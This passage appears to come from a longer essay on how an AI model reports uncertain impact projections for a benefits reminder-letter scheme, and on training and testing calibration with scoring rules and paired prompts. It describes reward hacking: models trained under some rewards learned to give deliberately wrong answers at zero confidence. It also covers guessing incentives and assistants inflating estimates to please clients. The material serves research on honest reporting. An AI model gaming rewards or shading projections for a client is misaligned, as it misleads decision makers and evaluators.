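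A 75% chance that the letters will break even could be based on hundreds of closely matched trials or on a guess, and the manager should rely on it much less if it is a guess. The label "medium confidence" would convey some of this difference, but stating how far the probability would move under other reasonable assumptions is more informative. A single label would also hide that the evidence for a low average effect of such schemes is good, while the evidence about how much they differ is weak.

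An assistant should therefore give a number whenever it can defend one, and add a word from a fixed scale if people will hear the projection read aloud or skim it. It should put the word and the number in the same sentence, as in "likely (about 75%)". It should be careful with reassuring words for serious risks. A 25% chance of losing money is "unlikely" on both scales, but a manager with no reserves may want to plan for it. If nobody can quantify a risk, such as a dispute with the claims office's staff, the assistant can describe what could happen instead of giving a number. It should never replace the size of an effect with words, because "a substantial rise" could mean a rise of almost any size.

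### When the reader wants one number

Manski retells a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Many managers also want a single number, and some have a form with space for only one.

The assistant should give the manager a number that suits how the manager will use it. The right number is the average, 3,100, for a budget that covers many schemes, and 900 for a public promise that the city wants a 90% chance of keeping.

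Staffing the claims office requires yet another number. Suppose that being unable to process an application for lack of staff costs three times as much as having staff for an application that never arrives. The cheapest plan is then to staff for the number of extra households that the city has a 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, chance of not exceeding, which is about 4,300.

If the purpose isn't clear, the assistant can write "3,100" in the box and put the range in the next sentence. If it refuses to choose, the manager has to enter a number without help, and 8,000 is the most memorable one available.

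### When the client wants a high number

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to draft a funding bid and adds that the funder will want to see a big impact. The assistant can argue for the letters without changing the estimate, by truthfully writing that they are cheap, that they have about a 75% chance of paying for themselves, and that households in the pilot town claimed more. It shouldn't present 5,300 as the expected result, or quote the pilot's 8 points without the estimate for the city.

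The developers' rules mostly support this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the October 2026 Spec the model can take a side when asked but should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Under the 2025 version, the assistant was not supposed to mislead third parties, which would include the funder, and deliberately omitting important facts counted as lying. But a user could override this default with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI warned only that using the output to mislead others might break its usage policies. Askell and colleagues generally put honesty ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict.

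Subtler pressure affects the choice of assumptions. If the reference class includes only nudges sent by letter, the estimate rises to 3,900 households. An analyst could honestly have chosen that class at the start. But if the client asks for it after seeing that it gives a higher estimate, the bid should report both estimates and the reason for preferring one.

The client may also benefit from using the lower figure. If the bid promises 8,000 households and the city gains 3,100, a scheme that paid for itself will look like a failure.

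### When a summary will drop the caveats

Projections often reach decision makers through a briefing note or a slide, and each rewrite can make them sound more certain. The assistant should assume that any caveat in a separate paragraph will be dropped. It can protect the most important caveats by putting them in the same sentence as the estimate: "The letters should add about 3,100 households (80% range 900 to 5,300), with a one-in-four chance of not covering their cost." An editor could still remove the uncertainty, but would have to cut it from the sentence deliberately instead of just leaving out a later paragraph.

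If readers will pass on only one figure, the chance of breaking even may be a better choice than the number of households. "A 75% chance of paying for itself" still includes the uncertainty when somebody copies it onto a slide, while "3,100 more households" looks like a fact. The chance of breaking even doesn't show how large the gain might be, so it works best when the decision is simply whether to go ahead. The assistant should draw the range on the chart itself, because a range that appears only in the caption will be lost when somebody copies the image.

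The assistant should also write the short version of the report, because it has the full analysis. A colleague who condenses the report an hour before a meeting may not know which caveats affect the decision.

### When no number is defensible

Suppose the city is considering a scheme with no real precedent, such as an AI agent that finds eligible households in tax records and files their claims for them. No trials exist, and the average effect of reminder letters is little help in predicting the effect of a scheme that removes the form. A central estimate with an 80% range would look just like the one for the letters but would be based on almost no evidence.

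The assistant can still work out what would have to be true for the scheme to succeed. If the agent needs 6,000 new claimants to cover its cost, and 60,000 eligible households don't yet claim, it has to succeed with one in ten of them. That is a rise of 6 points in take-up, more than four times the average for the government nudges. The assistant could then write:

> Nobody has tested a scheme like this, so there is no reliable estimate of its effect. It pays for itself if it gets at least one in ten of the households that do not claim now to claim. Ordinary reminders have rarely achieved that, but this scheme also removes the form. A test on 500 of these households would show whether one in ten is realistic.

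If the manager insists on a probability, the assistant can offer one and label it as a guess. It should not build a detailed simulation to support the guess, because the detail would make the number look measured.

### Do ranges lead to delay and cherry-picking?

One objection to ranges is that officials will use them as a reason to do nothing. Some evidence supports this, since development professionals gave less money to a programme when they saw wide confidence intervals for its effect. A manager who notices the 900 in "900 to 5,300" may delay the letters for a year even though the expected result is well above the break-even point.

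To discourage that delay, the assistant should show that waiting also does harm, rather than hide a real risk behind a single figure. If the letters would add 3,100 claimants, a year's delay means that about 3,100 households go without money they are entitled to for that year. The assistant can also give a hesitant manager an alternative to postponing the decision by including a recommendation and a cheap first step, such as the trial with 10,000 households. These approaches are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested whether they make officials less likely to delay.

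If the assistant states an 80% range, supporters may quote 5,300 and opponents 900, but anyone can reply that there is a one-in-ten chance of 5,300 or more. Without a range, each side can choose between rival single figures, which are often further apart. Manski calls these "dueling certitudes" and gives the example of the American health-care law of 2010. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, forecast that the law would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, forecast that it would increase them by $562 billion. Readers could not tell how unlikely either figure was.

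### Can a numerical range be falsely precise?

Manski's criticism of "incredible certitude" applies to many ranges as well as to single figures. Every conclusion depends on data and assumptions. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but give fewer people reason to believe it, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The letters' 80% range assumes a bell curve, a spread of 2 points and a difference of 1.5 points between the town and the city. Someone who doubts any of these has no reason to accept that the probability is 80%. A reader could also trust the range too much because it looks like an admission of uncertainty.

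His alternative is to report bounds that rest on weak assumptions. We might assume only that the pilot's confidence interval contains the town's true effect, and that the city's effect is within 4 points of the town's. The city's effect could then be anywhere from −1.9 to 17.9 points. This range is more credible than 0.9 to 5.3, but it doesn't show whether to send the letters.

One way Manski has proposed to decide in that position is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what the city gets and what it could have got with full knowledge. The letters could do anywhere from 3.9 points worse than the break-even point of 2 to 15.9 points better. If the city sends letters to a share δ of households, its regret is 3.9δ in the worst case for the letters and 15.9(1 − δ) in the best case. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal,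 at δ = 15.9/(15.9 + 3.9), or about 80% of households. If the city chooses the other 20% at random, it also gets a comparison group and can learn whether the letters worked.

The method has its own weaknesses, because the bound of 4 points is as much a judgement as the spread of 2, and the calculation ignores the 126 government trials, which are the best evidence available. The 80% range is therefore still worth reporting for the letters, but Manski is right that it shouldn't be reported alone. To meet his objection, the good version also states that the chance of falling short could be anywhere from 10% to 75%. An assistant that cut that line to save space would again make the projection look more precise than it is.

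Rounding the estimate helps a little. The calculation gives 3,130 households, but the range is 4,400 households wide, so the last two digits mean nothing and "about 3,000" is as justified as "about 3,100".

### Hedges that protect the writer

Some people make the opposite complaint, that assistants hedge too much, and they are often right. "Results may vary" is consistent with every possible outcome, so nobody can show that the writer was wrong. Readers also lose useful information among warnings that apply to everything. The hedged version of the projection, for example, leaves out the government trials. Stating a probability exposes the writer to more criticism, since anyone can compare a series of such statements with what happened.

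The assistant should keep a caveat only if it shows the reader which way the estimate could be wrong, roughly how far, or what to do about it. For example, "The pilot was small" should become "The pilot was small, so the true effect is probably less than the 8 points it measured," which gives the direction of the likely error. Applying this test to a draft will usually leave fewer, more precise caveats.

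Removing caveats simply because users dislike them is risky, however. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of its chat models, would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. The reduction in declarative phrasing suggests that the company was not just trying to make the model sound more certain. But users can tell only whether a caveat interrupts the conversation, not whether it will prove correct. The manager won't know for a year or more whether the warning about the letters was worth reading.

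## How can honest reporting be trained and tested against outcomes?

Developers can't use users' approval to teach an assistant which caveats to write if users can't tell whether a caveat is right when they read it. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Whether this leads to honest projections depends on what the grader scores highly.

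### Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

The simplest scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing always gives a higher average score than declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that most popular benchmarks score this way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it also got slightly fewer answers right, so a ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead. Developers use such rankings to choose between training methods.

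The same scoring would give an assistant no reason to state a range. Suppose a grader accepts any projection for the letters within half a point of the true effect. If an assistant expects an effect of 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7, its projection has a 23% chance of being accepted, whether the assistant writes "3,100 households" alone or adds the range. If it writes only that the letters may help, it gets no credit.

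One remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust its caution. They tried this with four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

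Penalties of this kind teach a model when not to answer. But the benefits manager needs an answer even when the assistant is unsure, so the score has to depend on the confidence the assistant states.

### The Brier penalty

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted it from the usual reward for a correct answer. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

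R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real confidence. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. In the letters example, suppose the assistant answers "yes, they will pay for themselves" and the true chance is 75%. Stating 75% gives an average reward of 0.56, and stating 95% gives 0.52. This difference is small compared with the random variation in any single result, so a model needs many outcomes to learn from it.

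A model can exploit the reward if the Brier penalty counts for too much relative to correctness. With the penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this strategy can outscore an honest attempt whenever the penalty has a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success scores −0.08 on average, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence scores 0. In their experiments, models trained with rewards that allowed this strategy learned to use it on some questions. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same weakness because its penalties have no upper limit.

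Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many of them. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Calibration error, six other question sets |
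|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. The proof describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, which training on one kind of question evidently doesn't produce on all kinds.

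### What the 2026 methods were tested on

Several newer methods try to improve calibration on unfamiliar questions. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalise confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on other reasoning and factual questions. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for the method of Damani and colleagues.

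*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the right-or-wrong result with a target based on how much a model's answers vary when asked the same question repeatedly. After training on trivia, the model had a calibration error of 3% on school mathematics problems. Training with the Brier score alone gave an error of 33%, no better than the untrained model's 32%. But variation between answers may be a poor target for projections, because a model can repeat the same wrong estimate every time.

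In the closest test to the manager's problem, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events 7 to 90 days ahead, such as whether American inflation would reach 4%. The model saw only articles from before a cut-off date. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score reduced calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057, and training with the logarithmic score reduced it to 0.043. Another proper rule, which puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50%, reduced it only to 0.095. All the rules reward honesty equally in theory, but they penalise particular mistakes more or less strongly, which affects what a model learns in limited training.

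A projection needs more than one probability. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each, and tested it on medical diagnosis, questions with missing information and programming. That format would suit separate scenarios, such as sending letters with and without extra claims staff.

For numerical predictions, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, treat a model's repeated predictions as one distribution and score them together. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which takes the predictions' average distance from the outcome and subtracts half their average distance from each other. Lower scores are better, and if a model always gives the same number, nothing is subtracted. Each prediction's reward depends on how much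 the group's score would worsen without it. In their example, a model predicts 3, 4 and 8, and the true value is 5. The 8 earns more than the 3, even though it is further from the true value, because it is the only prediction that is too high. This training improved accuracy and calibration in predicting the running time and memory use of computer programs and the properties of molecules.

None of these tests involved the effect of a programme on people. The methods could be applied to impact projections, but no one knows how well they would work.

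### Scoring a range

The interval score is a proper scoring rule for ranges. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × miss,

where the miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and each point of miss costs 10. The letters' range of 0.9 to 5.3 points therefore scores 4.4 if the true effect is 3. If the effect is 0.4, half a point below the range, the score is 4.4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9.4.

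This rewards honesty because the range with the best expected score leaves a 10% chance of the outcome falling on each side, as an 80% range should. Raising the top of the range by a tenth of a point always adds 0.1 to the score, but it also subtracts 1.0 when the outcome lies well above the range. The change therefore improves the expected score if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom.

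The table compares three ranges for an assistant whose estimate of the effect is 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.72.

| Range given as 80%, points | Width | Average penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.7 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 to 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| −2.0 to 8.2 | 10.2 | Less than 0.1 | 10.2 |

The first range looks precise but would contain the outcome only 27% of the time. The last would almost always contain it but would give the manager very little information. In a single city, the overconfident range would still score better than the honest one about 41% of the time, because the outcome often lands near the middle. The advantage of honesty appears only over many projections, as with the Brier penalty.

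Scores also need a common scale. Otherwise, a projection about a billion-pound budget would count for more than thousands of projections like the letters. Qin and Andriushchenko solve this by scoring logarithms, but a zero or negative effect has no logarithm. An alternative is to divide each score by a number fixed in advance, such as the spread of true effects in the reference class. For the letters, dividing 6.0 by 2 gives 3.0. Somebody other than the assistant should choose the number, because a large enough one makes any range look good.

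### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Turtel and colleagues could build thousands of questions from 18 months of news, but the city won't know the letters' lasting effect for a year or more. By then, newer models will have replaced the assistant that made the projection.

Trial results arrive faster, and Vivalt's method of matching registered plans with later results could supply training questions as well as tests. But a proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of the recorded results, even if those results are unrepresentative. An assistant trained on the filtered letter pilots from the earlier example would learn to forecast 7.5 points instead of the true 3, and would still score very well. It could also learn how programmes perform with keen participants and expert staff, then project the same results for an ordinary benefits office.

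Pilots paired with their larger trials would be better training material. The three reviews of health programmes described earlier analysed 200 such pairs in total, which is enough for a useful test but very little for training. The programmes also all tried to change health behaviour, and models' training data may already include the results.

A more awkward problem is that only adopted programmes produce outcomes. If the assistant's projection is too high, the city discovers the mistake after sending the letters, but if a low projection leads the city to drop the scheme, it never finds out that the projection was wrong. Training on the available outcomes would therefore correct excessive optimism but not excessive pessimism. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a system sends a message to one department and learns only whether that department was the right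 one.

The reward can make this worse, because the interval score is always a penalty. If rejected schemes carry no penalty, an assistant could reduce its total by discouraging managers from adopting anything uncertain. Comparing each score with that of a simple projection from the reference class would help, because the assistant could then earn credit by scoring better than the simple projection. A funder could also run small trials of a random tenth of the schemes it rejects and count each result ten times, so that rejected schemes carry their proper weight. These trials would cost money and would be hard to justify for schemes that might do harm.

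Even an adopted scheme may not yield a usable outcome. If the city writes to every household, it will know how many claimed but not how many would have claimed anyway. A comparison group solves this, but the measured effect will still contain sampling error. The trial of 10,000 households proposed earlier has a standard error of 0.76 points, so an honest 80% range for the true effect would contain the measured effect only about 76% of the time. The assistant would look slightly overconfident without having made a mistake. It should also record a range for the measured result, which for that trial would be 0.7 to 5.5 points.

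### The words around the number

In the experiments by Turtel and colleagues, the reward depended only on the final probability. An assistant trained this way could give a perfectly calibrated range and still call the letters "transformative" in the next sentence. A reader who remembers only the adjective gets no benefit from the training.

Tan and colleagues describe how Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to longer texts. The model attaches a confidence to every sentence and earns a reward based on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. That could work for a specific claim like "the pilot raised take-up by 8 points", but it can't settle whether a vague phrase like "a substantial rise" is correct. A method like SmoothScore can check claims against their sources, but not against what happens in the city.

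A simple check on the prose would be to hide the numbers and ask several readers how likely they think the letters are to pay for themselves. If the report gives a 75% chance and the readers estimate 95%, the prose overstates the likelihood. The same readers could then read the full report and estimate again, which would show whether seeing the number corrects their impression.

### Do raters and AI judges reward confidence?

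Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, often through a second model that learns to predict those preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that this training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. This is plausible because raters may mistake a firm tone for expertise.

The evidence for this assertion is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, but some of that training rewarded correct answers rather than raters' preferences. They also cite a 2023 study of models trained on human feedback, in which the models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Kalai and colleagues count human feedback among the methods that have reduced confident falsehoods. OpenAI cut caveats after user feedback, which shows that users'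 dislike of hedging can influence a model, although some of those caveats may have been useless.

AI judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their paper. A judge that makes such errors is unlikely to detect that a projection's 80% range should be twice as wide.

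A small experiment could directly test whether raters or AI judges prefer overconfident projections. Researchers could write pairs of reports with the same evidence and length, one with an honest range and one with a range that is much too narrow, and ask the judges which is better. If the judges have no preference, each version should win half the time. About 194 independent pairs would be enough to detect a 60% preference for the overconfident version with 80% power. A developer should run this test on its own raters before using their preferences to train an assistant that writes projections.

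### How many outcomes does a test need?

Suppose an assistant's 80% ranges really contain only 70% of outcomes. To discover this, an evaluator needs enough outcomes to rule out bad luck. By the usual standards, a test should wrongly accuse a calibrated assistant at most 5% of the time (the 5% level) and catch the overconfident one 80% of the time (80% power). The number of independent outcomes is then

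n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 137.

Halving the gap to be detected makes the test about four times as large. Telling 75% coverage from 80% takes about 528 outcomes.

Outcomes from the same study are not independent, because a surprise that affects one usually affects the others. If letters fail in a town because the post was late, the assistant will probably miss on first claims, completed claims and money paid. When each study supplies m outcomes, the required total grows by the factor

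1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between hits and misses within a study. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a study's outcomes are all hits or all misses. Vivalt's main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, or about 40 per paper. If ρ were 0.3, which is only a guess, the factor would be about 13, and the 1,459 questions would carry as much information as 113 independent ones. Adding questions from the same papers would barely help, since 36 papers could never be worth more than 36/0.3 = 120 independent outcomes.

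For GPT-6 Astra, Vivalt had only 21 papers, equivalent to at most 70 independent outcomes under the same assumption. A test of that size would reliably detect a problem only if true coverage had fallen to about 66%. The newer models' coverage was consistent with 80%, which is encouraging, but their true coverage could still be far enough below 80% to matter to the manager.

Projections can also be related even when they don't share a study. If 137 cities ask about reminder letters and the assistant uses the same reference class for each, one mistake in that class could make every range wrong. An evaluator should therefore count different kinds of programme as well as different cities.

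### Coverage by size of effect

Ranges that contain 80% of outcomes overall can still be too wide for small projected effects and too narrow for large ones. For example, they might contain 90% of outcomes for small effects but only 60% for large effects, and decision makers care most about the schemes with the largest projected effects. Evaluators should therefore also report coverage separately for small, medium and large effects. Detecting a 10-point shortfall in each of the three groups would take about 411 independent outcomes in total.

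Evaluators should group schemes by their projected effect, not their actual effect. In the letters' reference class, a few schemes have true effects above 5 points. With pilots as small as the town's, even a perfectly calibrated assistant's 80% ranges would contain the true effect for only about one in six of these schemes, because they are mostly ones whose results nobody could have foreseen. Qin and Andriushchenko grouped their questions by the true answer, so some of the poor coverage they found for very large numbers would appear even in a calibrated model. With grouping by projected effect, a calibrated assistant should reach 80% coverage in each group.

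### Paired prompts

Evaluators can run some tests without outcomes, such as giving the assistant the same evidence about the letters twice and changing only what the client wants. In one prompt, the manager says that the funder hopes to see a big impact. In the other, the manager says that the funder is looking for schemes to cut. The assistant should give the same estimate, range and chance of breaking even in both cases.

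The wishes in the prompt must not contain information about the programme. If the prompt says that the city council is enthusiastic, the assistant could reasonably conclude that the claims office will get more staff, and raise its estimate. A distant funder's hopes give it no such reason, because they don't affect delivery.

Small differences will appear by chance, so one run of each prompt is weak evidence of a real shift. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by the equivalent of about 0.4 percentage points of take-up. If projections for the letters vary as much, about 22 runs of each prompt would be enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.3 points. Those runs take minutes and cost far less than waiting for one city's results.

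An assistant could pass this test by giving every client the same range regardless of the evidence, so the evaluator also needs pairs in which the answer should change. If the pilot's standard error drops from 3 points to 0.75, the estimate should rise from 3.1 points to about 5.3. If the break-even point rises from 2 points to 4, the range should stay the same, but the chance of falling short should rise from 25% to 70%.

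Paired prompts can show that a client's wishes influence the projection, but they can't show that the projection is right. An assistant that gives every client the same wrong figure, such as 8,000, would pass the test. The test is still valuable because it measures a form of dishonesty directly and a developer can run it before releasing a model.

### A public log of projections

No single office will collect enough outcomes to check its assistant. A city that gets two usable results a year would need almost 70 years to collect 137. Offices would have to pool their projections in a public log, run by a body such as a national evaluation office.

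Each log entry should contain the date, the model and its version, the full prompt, the evidence supplied, the estimate, the range, the chance of passing the decision maker's threshold, the outcome measure, and the date it will be checked. Someone would later add the decision and the outcome. Vivalt's archive is a good template because it keeps the source documents, questions, forecasts and matching decisions together. Every projection from a participating office should enter the log automatically, before the decision. If offices could choose which projections to submit, they would tend to leave out embarrassing ones, and the log would have the same bias as the journals.

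Keeping the log would take a modest amount of staff time. Suppose it receives 200 projections a year, each entry takes half an hour, governments adopt 80 of the schemes, and following up each of those takes a day. The work would take about 93 working days a year, less than half of one full-time post. If half of the adopted schemes yield a measured effect, the log would gain 40 outcomes a year and reach 137 in about three and a half years, plus the wait for the last results. These figures are guesses, but the staff time would have to be many times higher to be a serious objection.

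To measure the letters' effect, the city could hold them back from a random 10,000 of its 100,000 households for six months. This would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. But on the central estimate, about 300 of those households would get their benefit up to six months late. Some cities would find that delay unacceptable. Others can't afford to write to everyone at once, so they could choose at random who gets the first letters without adding to the delay.

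Officials may also resist a public log because it would show which of their schemes had disappointed. Publishing results by model and type of programme, and naming an office only with its consent, would ease some of that fear but make the entries harder for outsiders to check.

The log would have to remain useful even though models are replaced quickly. If it stores the evidence exactly as the assistant received it, an evaluator can give the same evidence to a new model and score the new projection against the old outcome. This works only if the new model's training data didn't include that outcome. The log's maintainers could publish every projection immediately but keep a random share of the outcomes private for a few years, and let evaluators submit new projections to be scored against them.

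A record of past projections would become useful well before it reached 137 outcomes. The conformal method that Epstein and colleagues used to widen intervals needs only past ranges and their results. With 49 results, the margin for the next 80% range is the 40th smallest of the distances by which outcomes fell outside their ranges, where the distance is negative if the outcome fell inside. On the puzzles in their study, the correction lowered the average interval score by about 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals, so the better coverage more than made up for the extra width. For projections, 49 past results would give only a rough correction.
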